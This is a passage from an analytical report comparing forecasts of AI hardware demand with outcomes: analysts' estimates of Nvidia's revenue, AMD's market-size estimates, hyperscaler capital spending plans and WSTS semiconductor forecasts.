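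Visible Alpha's *Nvidia Post-GTC (GPU Technology Conference) 2024* (2024) reported that in March 2024 individual analysts' estimates of data-center revenue for fiscal 2026 ranged from $95.8 billion to $182.6 billion. Actual revenue was $193.7 billion, twice the lowest estimate and 6% above the highest.

Some forecasts were too high, though. In February 2024, the highest estimate for fiscal 2025 was $121.2 billion, 5% above the outcome. In November 2024, the highest estimate for fiscal 2026 was $212.5 billion, 10% above the outcome. About $10 billion of that miss came from H20 sales that Nvidia lost in 2025. With those sales, the estimate would have been only about 4% too high.

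Analysts also did better than a simple extrapolation at these horizons. Data-center revenue grew 217% in fiscal 2024. Repeating that growth would have given about $151 billion for fiscal 2025, 31% above the actual figure, whereas the February 2024 consensus was 17% below it. Repeating fiscal 2025's growth of 142% would have given $279 billion for fiscal 2026, against actual revenue of $193.7 billion. Analysts correctly expected growth to slow but misjudged by how much.

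Analysts were much less accurate about which chips Nvidia would sell than about its total data-center revenue. In November 2024 the consensus put revenue from Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation, at $3 to 4 billion in fiscal 2025 and $55.8 billion in fiscal 2026. Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell products in the January 2025 quarter alone, and well over $100 billion in fiscal 2026. The forecast of the total was much closer because customers bought Blackwell in place of older chips. A Blackwell chip delivers far more H100-equivalents than a Hopper chip, and more per dollar, so converting the November consensus into computing power would have produced an underestimate larger than the 13% error in revenue.

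### Four years ahead

For the two longest forecasts in the table, Visible Alpha added up the consensus for each year from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2027. The total was $113 billion on 1 January 2023, a month after ChatGPT appeared, and $364 billion a year later.

Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $47.5 billion for fiscal 2024, $115.2 billion for fiscal 2025 and $193.7 billion for fiscal 2026. It reported roughly $75 billion, $89 billion and $107.6 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, bringing the total so far to about $628 billion. If data centers keep their 93% share of Nvidia's revenue and the company only meets its guidance for the January 2027 quarter, the four-year total will be close to $750 billion. That would be 6.6 times the January 2023 forecast and about twice the January 2024 forecast.

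Nvidia's data-center revenue in the October 2026 quarter alone was 95% of what analysts in January 2023 had expected for all four years.

That first forecast was too low even given what was known at the time. Its total of $113 billion implies growth of about 27% a year from fiscal 2023, when data-center revenue was growing at 41%. Analysts had assumed a slowdown before there was any sign of one. The naive baseline of continued 41% growth would have given about $152 billion, which is closer but still too low by a factor of five.

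In January 2024, by contrast, the analysts' forecast was closer than extrapolation. They forecast $364 billion in total data-center revenue for fiscal 2024 through 2027, about half the likely outcome. Extending fiscal 2024's growth rate for three more years gives about $2.2 trillion, almost three times the likely outcome. The analysts already had results for nearly all of fiscal 2024, so their error was in the three years that followed. By January 2026, with one year left in the forecast period, actual revenue had reached $356 billion, 98% of the four-year forecast.

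The factor of six reflects more than the normal error of a four-year forecast. Both sums covered the same four years, and when analysts made them mattered far more than the one-year difference in horizon. In January 2023, analysts had to anticipate a change in what the chips were used for, while in January 2024 they had to judge how long a boom already visible to everyone would last.

### Nvidia's own longer-range statements

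Until late 2025, Nvidia gave investors formal guidance for one quarter at a time. It has since made three kinds of longer-range statement, which have changed expectations more than the analysts' own work has.

In October 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia could already see $500 billion of revenue from Blackwell and its successor Rubin, from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. The figure included networking and consisted largely of orders in hand, which set a minimum, and Nvidia said at the time that it expected more. Nvidia's data-center revenue from February 2025 to October 2026 was about $465 billion, and the January 2027 quarter should bring the total to about $585 billion. Perhaps $15 to 20 billion of that came from the older Hopper chips, so the outcome will be some 10 to 15% above Huang's figure. A year earlier, analysts had underestimated fiscal 2026 by a similar margin, with the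 outcome 13% above their consensus.

In March 2026 Huang raised the order figure to at least $1 trillion through 2027. Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028 implies a much larger total, which again suggests that the company's order figures tend to be too low.

On 26 August 2026, Kress told analysts that Nvidia's revenue would grow by approximately 70% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. This was the first forecast Nvidia had given for a full year ahead (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Analysts had expected growth of 44%, to roughly $570 billion, and Morningstar's estimate was about the same. The new forecast implied revenue of close to $700 billion, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*.

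In the transcript of NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress called the 70% forecast a supply-constrained outlook. According to Webull, she said that customers' forecasts pointed to growth "doubling next year", and CFO Dive reported that she expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028. The analysts' 44% was therefore mostly an estimate of how much customers would want to spend, while Nvidia's 70% was an estimate of how much it could get made.

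Nvidia raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue growth to about 75% on 17 November 2026. Huang had resigned five days earlier, and Kress presented the results as interim chief executive. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, she attributed the increase to stronger demand and extra supply, and said the forecast allowed for how soon data centers would be ready and whether customers could raise the money. The board reinstated Huang later that month. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026) reported that Kress, who had returned to serving only as finance chief, repeated the forecast on 1 December.

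The increase comes from a higher base as well as the extra five percentage points. Nvidia's three reported quarters and its guidance for the fourth add up to about $424 billion for fiscal 2027. Growth of 75% from there gives about $740 billion, which is 30% more than analysts expected before August.

To meet the forecast, revenue would have to grow by about 18% every quarter from the January 2027 level, after adjusting for that quarter's extra week. Revenue grew by 18% and 20% in the last two quarters, so the forecast assumes that an exceptional pace will continue for another year. The forecast is credible on the supply side because Nvidia has already contracted to buy $203 billion of components and capacity for fiscal 2028, roughly the cost of producing that much revenue at the profit margin it expects.

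Nvidia's record on quarterly guidance is a poor reason to add another 5% to the annual forecast. The company gains from setting a quarterly figure that it can exceed, but in August 2026 a high annual forecast helped reassure investors worried about an AI bubble and gave suppliers a reason to expand. Nvidia also has no track record of forecasting this far ahead, and much more can go wrong in a year than in the two months that remain when it issues quarterly guidance.

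Even if Nvidia brings in the $740 billion, the computing power it supplies could grow by more or less than 75%. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had been absorbing higher component costs to honor existing orders and planned to raise prices in fiscal 2028 to recover those costs. Higher prices would account for some of the revenue growth. Vera Rubin, which brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, should raise computing power relative to revenue if it delivers more computing power per dollar than Blackwell, as each recent generation has compared with its predecessor.

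## AMD's forecasts of the AI accelerator market

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in data-center GPUs, has repeatedly estimated the total addressable market for AI accelerators from all sellers. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, gave the first estimate in June 2023, three weeks after Nvidia's guidance had surprised investors. She expected the market to grow from about $30 billion that year to over $150 billion in 2027, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In December 2023 she raised her estimates to $45 billion for 2023 and about $400 billion for 2027.

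The table lists AMD's main estimates since then. The later ones cover different years and, in some cases, different products.

| Date | Estimate | Starting point | Growth per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | over $150 billion in 2027 | $30 billion in 2023 | over 50% | data-center AI accelerators |
| December 2023 | about $400 billion in 2027 | $45 billion in 2023 | about 70% | data-center AI accelerators |
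| October 2024 | $500 billion in 2028 | $45 billion in 2023 | over 60% | data-center AI accelerators |
| November 2025 | over $1 trillion in 2030 | about $200 billion in 2025 | about 40% | accelerators, processors (CPUs) and networking chips for data centers |
| July 2026 | about $1.4 trillion in 2030 | about $200 billion in 2025 | over 45% | data-center AI accelerators |
| July 2026 | about $2 trillion in 2030 | $365 billion in 2025 | about 40% | all AMD's markets, including PCs and embedded chips |
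| September 2026 | $2–3 trillion in 2030 | – | – | apparently all AMD's markets |
| October 2026 | close to $1.5 trillion in 2030 | – | – | data-center AI accelerators |

The December 2023 figures come from Reuters' *AMD forecasts $45 billion AI chip market this year* (2023) and Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate* (2023). The October 2024 and July 2026 figures come from AMD's slides, *Advancing AI 2024* (2024) and AMD (2026). Su repeated the $1.4 trillion forecast in August 2026. Millward's *AMD Q2 Earnings* (2026) gives the growth rate as 55%, but growth at that rate from $200 billion would reach nearly $1.8 trillion, so the 45% on AMD's slide is more likely to be right.

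### What changed besides the forecast

In November 2025, AMD forecast that the AI market would be worth $1 trillion in 2030, compared with its earlier forecast of $500 billion in 2028. CRN Asia's *AMD sees 'very clear path' to double-digit share* (2025) pointed out that the older forecast covered only accelerators, while the new one also included CPUs and networking. If the accelerator market reached $500 billion in 2028 and kept growing at the rate AMD forecast in October 2024, it would be worth about $1.3 trillion in 2030. The new forecast was therefore lower than an extension of the old one, even though it counted more products.

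The July 2026 estimate was a real increase, but the size of the increase depends on how much of the $1 trillion estimate from November 2025 was for accelerators. In November AMD expected the server CPU market to grow by about 18% a year, according to the transcript of its May 2026 earnings call (AMD (2026)). The market would then grow from $26 billion in 2025, AMD's figure, to about $60 billion in 2030. That would leave roughly $940 billion of the $1 trillion for accelerators and networking together. In July AMD put accelerators alone at $1.4 trillion, about 50% more.

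Part of this increase may come from another change in what AMD counts. S&P Global (2026) describes the $1.4 trillion as the market for accelerators and systems. AMD began production shipments of complete racks that year, each combining 72 GPUs with CPUs and networking. If the estimate includes the value of such racks, it covers products that were not in the 2023 estimates.

AMD's forecast of the 2030 server CPU market rose much faster, from an implied $60 billion to more than $120 billion in May 2026 and about $220 billion in July, mainly because AMD expected AI agents to need many more CPUs. That increase would have raised a forecast of the whole data-center market even if the accelerator forecast had stayed the same.

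The $2 trillion estimate is the easiest to misread because it covers data centers, PCs, edge devices and embedded processors (AMD, 2026). According to AMD's slides, accelerators and server CPUs made up only $226 billion of the $365 billion starting point in 2025. In September 2026 Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, said the total could reach $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Asianet Newsable (2026) called this the market for "AI chips", while IBTimes Australia's *AMD Stock Climbs After Management Lifts 2027 Data Center Outlook* (2026) called it the AI market and gave only the $2 trillion figure. Reading Hu's range as a forecast of accelerator sales would overstate AMD's actual forecast by 40% to 110%. In October Su said she expected accelerators to approach $1.5 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

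### The forecasts against sales

None of the target years has ended, but the forecasts' starting points and growth rates imply a figure for each year in between. The table gives these figures in billions of dollars, assuming steady growth.

| Forecast made | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 45 | 67 | 100 |
| December 2023 | 78 | 134 | 232 |
| October 2024 | 73 | 118 | 191 |
| July 2026 | – | – | 295 |
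| Sales | at least 107 | about 200 | probably over 300 |

The sales figures are approximate. The 2024 figure is the sum of Nvidia's data-center revenue excluding networking, about $102 billion, and AMD's accelerator sales, just over $5 billion. It leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the true total was higher. The 2025 figure is AMD's estimate from July 2026, which is consistent with Gartner's estimate that sales of AI processors exceeded $200 billion. For 2026, Nvidia is on course for about $390 billion of data-center revenue. If a fifth of that is networking, its accelerator sales alone will be a little over $300 billion.

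Every AMD forecast that can be tested was too low. In 2025, sales were about three times the path of the June 2023 forecast and had already passed the $150 billion it gave for 2027. The December 2023 forecast was much closer, but sales were still about 1.4 times its path in 2024 and 1.5 times in 2025. In 2026 or soon afterwards, the market will probably pass the $400 billion that AMD forecast in December 2023 for 2027.

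On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of the increase in AMD's forecast between June and December 2023 came from a higher starting point, because AMD had raised its estimate of 2023 accelerator sales by 50%. The rest came from a higher forecast growth rate.

In October 2024 AMD forecast a $500 billion market in 2028, a worse forecast than the $400 billion in 2027 it had predicted ten months earlier. Together, the two forecasts implied growth of only 25% in 2028, but Su described growth of more than 60% a year up to 2028, which would put 2027 at about $310 billion. Either AMD had lowered its 2027 forecast without saying so, or it expected a sudden slowdown and described it as steady growth. Steady growth at the rate Su described implied sales of $73 billion in 2024, a year that was already more than three quarters over, and actual sales were at least 47% higher. By July 2026 Su said that the $500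 billion "looks conservative", according to Futurum Group's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026).

The July 2026 forecast may also prove too low. If Nvidia meets its own forecast for the year ending in January 2028, its accelerators alone will bring in roughly $550 billion that year. The whole market could then reach $1.4 trillion in 2030 by growing less than 40% a year, well below its recent rate. Growth has to slow at some point, but the analysts who assumed a slowdown in early 2023 were far too early.

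### AMD's guidance for its own accelerators

AMD also forecast its own accelerator sales for 2024, the first full year of its MI300 chips. Those sales came to a little over $5 billion.

| Date of guidance | AMD's accelerator sales in 2024 | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|
| late 2023 | $2 billion | about 2.5 |
| January 2024 | over $3.5 billion | about 1.4 |
| April 2024 | over $4 billion | about 1.25 |
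| Summer 2024 | over $4.5 billion | about 1.1 |
| October 2024 | over $5 billion | about 1.0 |

MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024) records the January increase, and Creative Strategies' *AMD's Data Center Surge* (2024) quotes Su on the last increase. The first figure was a minimum. Reuters reported in December 2023 that AMD had secured enough supply for well over $2 billion in sales. AMD's annual guidance, like Nvidia's quarterly guidance, was thus an amount it was almost sure to reach.

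AMD's late 2023 guidance for its own sales was too low by a factor of 2.5, while its market forecast from the same weeks was too low for 2024 by a factor of about 1.4. The larger error for its own sales is unsurprising for a new product, because one large customer could change AMD's total but hardly affect the market's.

AMD's share of the market in dollars, at most 5% in 2024, also understates its share of computing power. Su expected AMD to ship 500,000 MI300X chips that year, according to Fierce Sensors. If it did, the average price was about $10,000 per chip, compared with about $25,000 for Nvidia's Hopper chips. The MI300X has about 1.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so at those prices a dollar bought roughly three times as much peak computing power from AMD as from Nvidia. How much useful work customers got from the chips depended on software, where Nvidia had a long lead.

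AMD's newer targets have risen too. In November 2025 it expected annual data-center revenue to reach $100 billion within five years, according to TrendForce (2025). By September 2026 it expected about $70 billion in 2027, including a little over $40 billion from AI GPUs. In early November Su said that data-center AI revenue would grow faster in 2027 than AMD had projected 90 days before, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026). Given AMD's record, these figures may be best treated as minimums. But the 2024 guidance was for a single chip in a server that customers already knew how to install, whereas sales in 2027 depend on scarce memory and packaging and on large racks that AMD started shipping only in September 2026.

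### Intel's missed target

Intel's forecast for its Gaudi accelerator was too high. In April 2024 Pat Gelsinger, then its chief executive, said Intel expected more than $500 million of accelerator revenue in the second half of the year. At the end of October he said Intel would not reach $500 million for the year. He blamed the move between versions of the chip and software that was hard to use. Intel did not say how much it had sold, so the outcome ratio is known only to be below 1.

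Intel missed its target in a year when the market more than doubled and AMD sold ten times what Intel had hoped to sell. Intel missed because of its product, so a correct forecast of the market would not have helped. Gelsinger said in January 2024 that Intel's pipeline of possible accelerator deals for the year was well above $2 billion, so Intel set its target expecting most of them to fall through.

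Intel's error would have made almost no difference to a forecast of total supply, because $500 million was less than half a percent of accelerator sales in 2024. Adding up each company's guidance would still have given a forecast far too low for that year, because the amount by which AMD's and Nvidia's guidance was too low was many times the amount by which Intel's was too high.

### Are the market estimates marketing?

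AMD gains when investors believe that its market is huge. On the day of its November 2025 investor event, its shares fell nearly 4%, then recovered during Su's speech about the $1 trillion market (LongPort). They rose about 6% after Hu's remarks in September 2026. AMD also risks little if its forecasts are wrong. AMD (2025) lists its total addressable market among the forward-looking statements that it has no obligation to update. The October 2024 slide gives AMD as the source of the $500 billion forecast. In January 2024, analyst Matthew Ramsay asked Su what was behind the $400 billion forecast and said that he had been getting the question a lot (Insider Monkey).

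So far AMD's forecasts have been too low, whereas salesmanship should have made them too high. Forecasters with no accelerators to sell did worse. In May 2024, Gartner estimated that year's server accelerator sales at $21 billion, though its figure may have covered only chips. The growth path AMD forecast in December 2023 implied $78 billion for the same year.

AMD wasn't much more optimistic than Wall Street either. Its December 2023 forecast adds up to about $490 billion for 2023 to 2026. A few weeks later, analysts expected Nvidia alone to earn $364 billion from data centers over almost the same period, about three quarters of AMD's total for all sellers. AMD seems to have been repeating what informed people already expected, and both forecasts were too low for the same reason.

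AMD's low estimates all come from a single boom, so they count as little more than one observation and don't show that sellers are generally cautious. In 2017, Nvidia estimated that the data-center market would reach $30 billion in 2020, which was several times its own data-center sales that year. Both companies probably had an incentive to exaggerate, but in AMD's case demand grew fast enough to hide it.

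The marketing is easier to see in AMD's choice of headline number, which has grown sixfold since October 2024, from $500 billion to as much as $3 trillion. Moving the target year from 2028 to 2030 accounts for a factor of about 2.6 at the growth rate AMD forecast in October 2024, and adding CPUs, PCs and embedded chips accounts for most of the rest. AMD's 2030 estimate for accelerators alone, $1.4 to 1.5 trillion, is only about 10% higher than that growth rate implies.

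## Capital spending plans of the large cloud companies

More than half of Nvidia's data-center revenue comes from hyperscalers, so their capital spending plans are the closest thing to a forecast of chip demand from the buyers themselves. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta tell investors roughly how much they expect to spend over a year and revise the figure each quarter.

### Plans, revisions and outcomes

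At the start of 2024, analysts' consensus implied that hyperscaler capex would grow by about 20% that year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). The four hyperscalers had spent $155 billion in 2023, so 20% growth would have taken them to about $186 billion, but they spent $251 billion. Companies also misjudged their own spending late in the year. In October 2024, Amazon said it would spend $75 billion that year, but it spent $83.9 billion.

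The next table gives 2025 figures in billions of dollars. The outcomes are Charles Fitzgerald's yearly totals from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. His totals include servers acquired through finance leases. The late plans come from Deriv's *Big tech's 2025 AI capex race*.

| | 2024 outcome | Plan for 2025, early in the year | Plan for 2025, November | 2025 outcome | Outcome ÷ early plan |
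|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.9 | 105 | over 125 | 134.7 | 1.28 |
| Microsoft | 75.6 | 80 (fiscal year to June 2025) | – | 118 | – |
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 75 | about 91 | 91.5 | 1.22 |
| Meta | 39.2 | 60–65 | 70–72 | 72.2 | 1.16 |
| Total | 251 | – | – | 416 | – |

The three companies with calendar-year plans spent 16 to 28% more than they had planned in January or February. By November, Alphabet's and Meta's plans were within 2% of their actual spending.

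The 2026 plans come mainly from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and are again in billions of dollars. Microsoft gave no calendar-year figure at first, so its starting figure is Fitzgerald's estimate.

| | Start of 2026 | Revisions up to July | October | Spent by end of September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | about 180 |
| Microsoft | over 140 | 190, then 175 | 170 | 118 |
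| Alphabet | 175–185 | about 190, then 195–205 | 195–205 | 132 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 86 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | over 515 |

Microsoft's plan is the only one in either table that fell. Delfineo (2026), a news digest, reported the $190 billion figure in April. In the quarter ending in September, Microsoft spent $45.2 billion after forecasting $50 billion, an outcome ratio of 0.90. An investor-relations executive blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said the underlying plans had not changed, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

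The October plans also differ in how well they fit spending so far this year. To meet its plan, Alphabet would have to spend $63 to 73 billion in the last quarter, up from $51 billion in the third, and Meta $49 to 59 billion, up from $35 billion. Amazon would have to cut its spending roughly in half, from $79 billion to about $40 billion. Amazon's plan covers only cash spending, but leases account for just a few billion dollars of that gap, so the plan is probably too low.

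Estimates of capex growth vary because analysts count capex differently. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (February 2026) cited Bloomberg's count of about $650 billion planned for 2026, up 81% from $359 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's figures for the same companies, $640 billion and $416 billion, give a rise of 54%. Comparing Bloomberg's 81% with Fitzgerald's growth rate for 2025 would have suggested an acceleration that Fitzgerald's own figures did not show at the time.

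### The consensus against a simple rule

At the start of 2025, the consensus again implied that capital spending would grow roughly 20%. Goldman Sachs found that it grew more than 50% in both 2024 and 2025. In December 2025, the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion. Fortune's *Tech companies may only get half the profit they need* reports that Goldman put 2025 spending at roughly $400 billion, so the consensus implied growth of about 32%.

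The naive baseline is the previous year's growth rate. For 2024, this is the 3% fall in 2023 that *Webscale Market Review, 4Q24* reports for a wider group of internet companies. The 2026 outcome is the midpoint of the October plans.

| Year | Consensus growth | Naive baseline | Actual growth | Outcome ÷ consensus | Outcome ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 20% | −3% | 62% | 1.35 | 1.67 |
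| 2025 | about 20% | 62% | 66% | 1.38 | 1.02 |
| 2026 | about 32% | 66% | about 75% | 1.33 | 1.06 |

The analysts' forecasts were too low by about the same factor each year. They were more accurate than the simple rule in 2024, when growth changed direction, but much less accurate in the next two years, because both times the analysts assumed a slowdown that didn't happen. In December 2025 they expected year-on-year growth to fall to 25% by the end of 2026, but it was 84% in the third quarter. In October 2025 JPMorgan forecast growth of 60% for 2025, which was nearly right, but made a similar error in forecasting 30% for 2026 (Fortune (2025)).

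The baseline, which assumes that last year's growth will repeat, was accurate for two years, but both were part of the same boom. It will miss the end of that boom by a wide margin.

### Plans and forecasts for 2027

None of the four companies has published a capital spending figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Other forecasters have published numerical estimates for 2027.

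| Made | Forecaster | Companies covered | 2027 capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | consensus, as Goldman reported it | hyperscalers | about $920 billion |
| June 2026 | Goldman Sachs | hyperscalers | about $1.1 trillion |
| August 2026 | Nvidia | five largest hyperscalers | about $1.3 trillion |
| October 2026 | TrendForce | nine, four of them Chinese | over $1.5 trillion |
| autumn 2026 | Bank of America | hyperscalers | up to $1.16 trillion |
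| November 2026 | consensus, as Jefferies reported it | the four | $1.04 trillion |

The June figures appear in Griffmag, which adds that Goldman's most optimistic scenario was $1.4 trillion. The November consensus comes from the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). That consensus implies growth of about 42% in 2027. Repeating 2026's growth would bring spending to about $1.3 trillion, and an underestimate like those of the past three years would put it near $1.4 trillion. In those years, however, the companies could pay for most of their capex from their own cash.

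The four companies also account for a shrinking share of AI investment. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimated that the usual hyperscaler total, then $794 billion, left out about $200 billion of AI investment worldwide, mostly by private companies and firms outside the United States. Goldman projects that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, so it also expects growth to slow sharply, but in 2028, a year later than the analysts expected. SpaceX, which listed its shares in June, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

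### A forecast that the forecaster carries out

A large cloud company sets its capital budget by estimating how much computing its customers and its own products will need a year or two later. It then orders the chips and buildings itself, so its spending matches the plan unless suppliers fail to deliver or managers change their minds. An accurate spending plan is therefore good evidence of what chipmakers will sell, but the company may still have misjudged demand and end up with half-empty data centers.

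Contracts make the plans harder to reverse. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of obligations such as leases that had not yet begun. That is more than five times its 2026 capex, although the commitments stretch past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Suppliers expand capacity when they see such contracts, which makes the next year's plan easier to carry out.

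The demand forecast has to be tested against a different outcome, such as cloud revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. This growth supports the companies' judgment, but some of the demand depends on investors' money. The AI developer Anthropic had quarterly revenue of $17 billion and computing costs of $17.5 billion, according to Portfolio's *A Big Tech nem lassít az AI-adatközpontokkal* (2026). Alphabet sells computing to Anthropic and is also one of its shareholders.

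### How much capex becomes computing power

Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget in the third quarter on servers and networking and 35% on data centers. At Microsoft, short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs, made up 75% of capex, up from 66% in the previous three quarters, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*. Amazon's cloud business accounted for about 65% of Amazon's capex, since the company also builds warehouses and satellites. If Amazon's cloud business and Meta divide their spending as Alphabet does, a little under 60% of the four companies' capex went to servers and networking.

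Accelerators are an even smaller share. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, a German stock-market article, puts the four companies' spending for the quarter at roughly $203 billion. Nvidia's $60.1 billion in revenue from hyperscalers equals about 30% of that. The two quarters end a month apart, and Nvidia's figure may include other hyperscalers. It also leaves out chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

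The share of capex spent on chips can change quickly, so total capex is a limited guide to chip demand. In 2023 capex at the wider group of internet companies fell by 3% while Nvidia's data-center revenue tripled, because buyers moved money from other equipment to GPUs. Amazon's cloud business and Meta both cut capex that year. The boom did not appear in total capex until 2024.

Higher prices also reduce how much compute a budget buys. Microsoft's finance chief said that the company's spending on short-lived assets included higher memory and storage costs, and TrendForce expects more expensive components to raise server rack prices in 2027 (EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026)). If a company raises its budget by 42%, as the consensus implies, and the same server costs 15% more, it can buy only about 23% more servers. Newer chips that do more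 per dollar would offset some of the price increase.

Capex also leaves out some of the computing power that companies use. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller GPU providers and books much of the cost as an operating expense. Meta owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. The outside investors' 80% share will probably never appear in Meta's capex.

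### Forecasts of a cutback

Since 2024 critics have argued that AI earns too little to justify this spending. In *AI's $600B Question*, published in June 2024, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated that the industry would need about $600 billion of revenue to pay back a year's purchases, far more than AI was earning. He took Nvidia's expected yearly sales rate, doubled it to cover buildings and energy, and doubled it again to leave the chips' users a profit margin. Cahn expected investors to lose money but gave no date for a fall in spending.

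By the same arithmetic, Nvidia's latest data-center sales would require about $1.7 trillion in revenue. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took in about $110 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $440 billion, much of it unrelated to AI. The gap Cahn described has grown in dollars. The comparison makes the gap look worse than it is, because chips earn money for several years and Google and Meta use many of theirs to improve their own advertising and products.

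Goldman Sachs also published a sceptical report that month, *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* In it, Jim Covello, Goldman's head of equity research, doubted that the technology could solve problems valuable enough to repay the roughly $1 trillion that companies were expected to spend in the coming years. Other Goldman researchers disagreed in the same report, and Covello warned that bubbles can take a long time to burst. The four companies alone have spent about $1 trillion since then, and it is not yet clear whether that money will earn a return.

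In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed close to the best American ones, after reporting a very low cost for the final training run of the model it was based on. Investors concluded that developers would need fewer chips, and on 27 January Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value. Within two weeks Meta stood by its plan for $60 to 65 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet announced $75 billion and Amazon about $105 billion. All three then spent more than they had planned, so the prediction of lower spending was wrong. Efficiency could still reduce demand later, once fewer customers are waiting for capacity.

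In February 2025 the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had pulled out of data-center leases, which many readers took as the first sign of a glut. The report was partly right. Microsoft slowed its building in this period, and Platformonomics reports that it abandoned gigawatts of leases. Microsoft also told investors that capex growth would slow, then reversed the guidance a quarter later. Its capex grew by 56% in 2025, the lowest rate of the four companies, after growing by 83% in 2024. Microsoft was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI at the time, which may explain the pause better than weak demand does.

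Goldman expected growth in AI spending to begin slowing in 2026, according to the Fortune article. That has not happened so far. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause, but this can't be checked until the 2027 results are out.

The sceptics' central claim has not really been tested, because until recently the four companies didn't need AI to pay for itself. In 2025 they had operating cash flow of about $580 billion, mostly from advertising, software and established cloud services, and capex of $416 billion. Their free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capex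 equalled 121% of its operating cash flow. The company also sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares.

Further growth therefore depends more on lenders. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. On Bank of America's estimate for 2027, the hyperscalers would be about $163 billion short of covering their capex. Jefferies reported in November that the extra interest investors demand on corporate bonds had risen noticeably, and CNA reported that the cost of insuring Meta's debt against default was at a record high.

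The companies still have room to borrow. Alphabet held $265 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, and Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive. Oracle, which started with far less cash, told investors in October that its capex would peak this fiscal year and next, and that it would raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030.

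## The chip industry's forecasts of its own total sales

The cloud companies' budgets pay for buildings and networks as well as chips. Chipmakers forecast chip demand more directly, by estimating what their whole industry will sell, from AI accelerators and memory to the controllers in cars. The trade body World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) publishes the best-known forecast, and research firms such as Gartner and Omdia publish their own. From 2019 to 2025, WSTS's year-ahead forecasts missed by about 10% on average. Its forecast for 2026 was too low by almost half, mostly because memory prices rose several-fold.

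### How WSTS makes its forecast

Experts from WSTS's member companies meet in May and November, and WSTS publishes its forecast about two weeks later. The public sees only the main product groups, while members get the full detail. During the pandemic the experts entered their forecasts in an online tool instead of meeting, according to WSTS's *Press Archive*.

WSTS also publishes updates in February and August without making new forecasts. It replaces the forecast for the latest quarter with actual sales and applies the experts' existing growth rates to later quarters. Suppose the experts had forecast sales of 100 in the second quarter and 110 in the third, a 10% increase. If actual second-quarter sales are 120, the updated third-quarter forecast is 132.

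### Experts against statistical models

Steinmeister and Pauly (2024), in *Human Vs. Machines*, tested both kinds of WSTS forecast against eight statistical and machine-learning models and the median of the eight. Steinmeister was working at the chipmaker Infineon as well as at a university. They used monthly sales in 110 product categories, some going back to 1991. They compared forecasts of the current quarter from January 2018 to August 2023, including 11 from the WSTS experts and 12 recalculations.

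They used three measures of error. The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses in dollars. The mean squared error squares each miss first, so a few large misses can dominate the average. The mean absolute percentage error gives a small product category the same weight as a large one.

In the first test, the models had sales data only up to the end of the previous quarter, so they forecast three months ahead. In the second, they also had data for the first month of the quarter, so they forecast only two months ahead. For each measure, the table gives the best model's error divided by WSTS's error, so a value below 1 means the model was more accurate.

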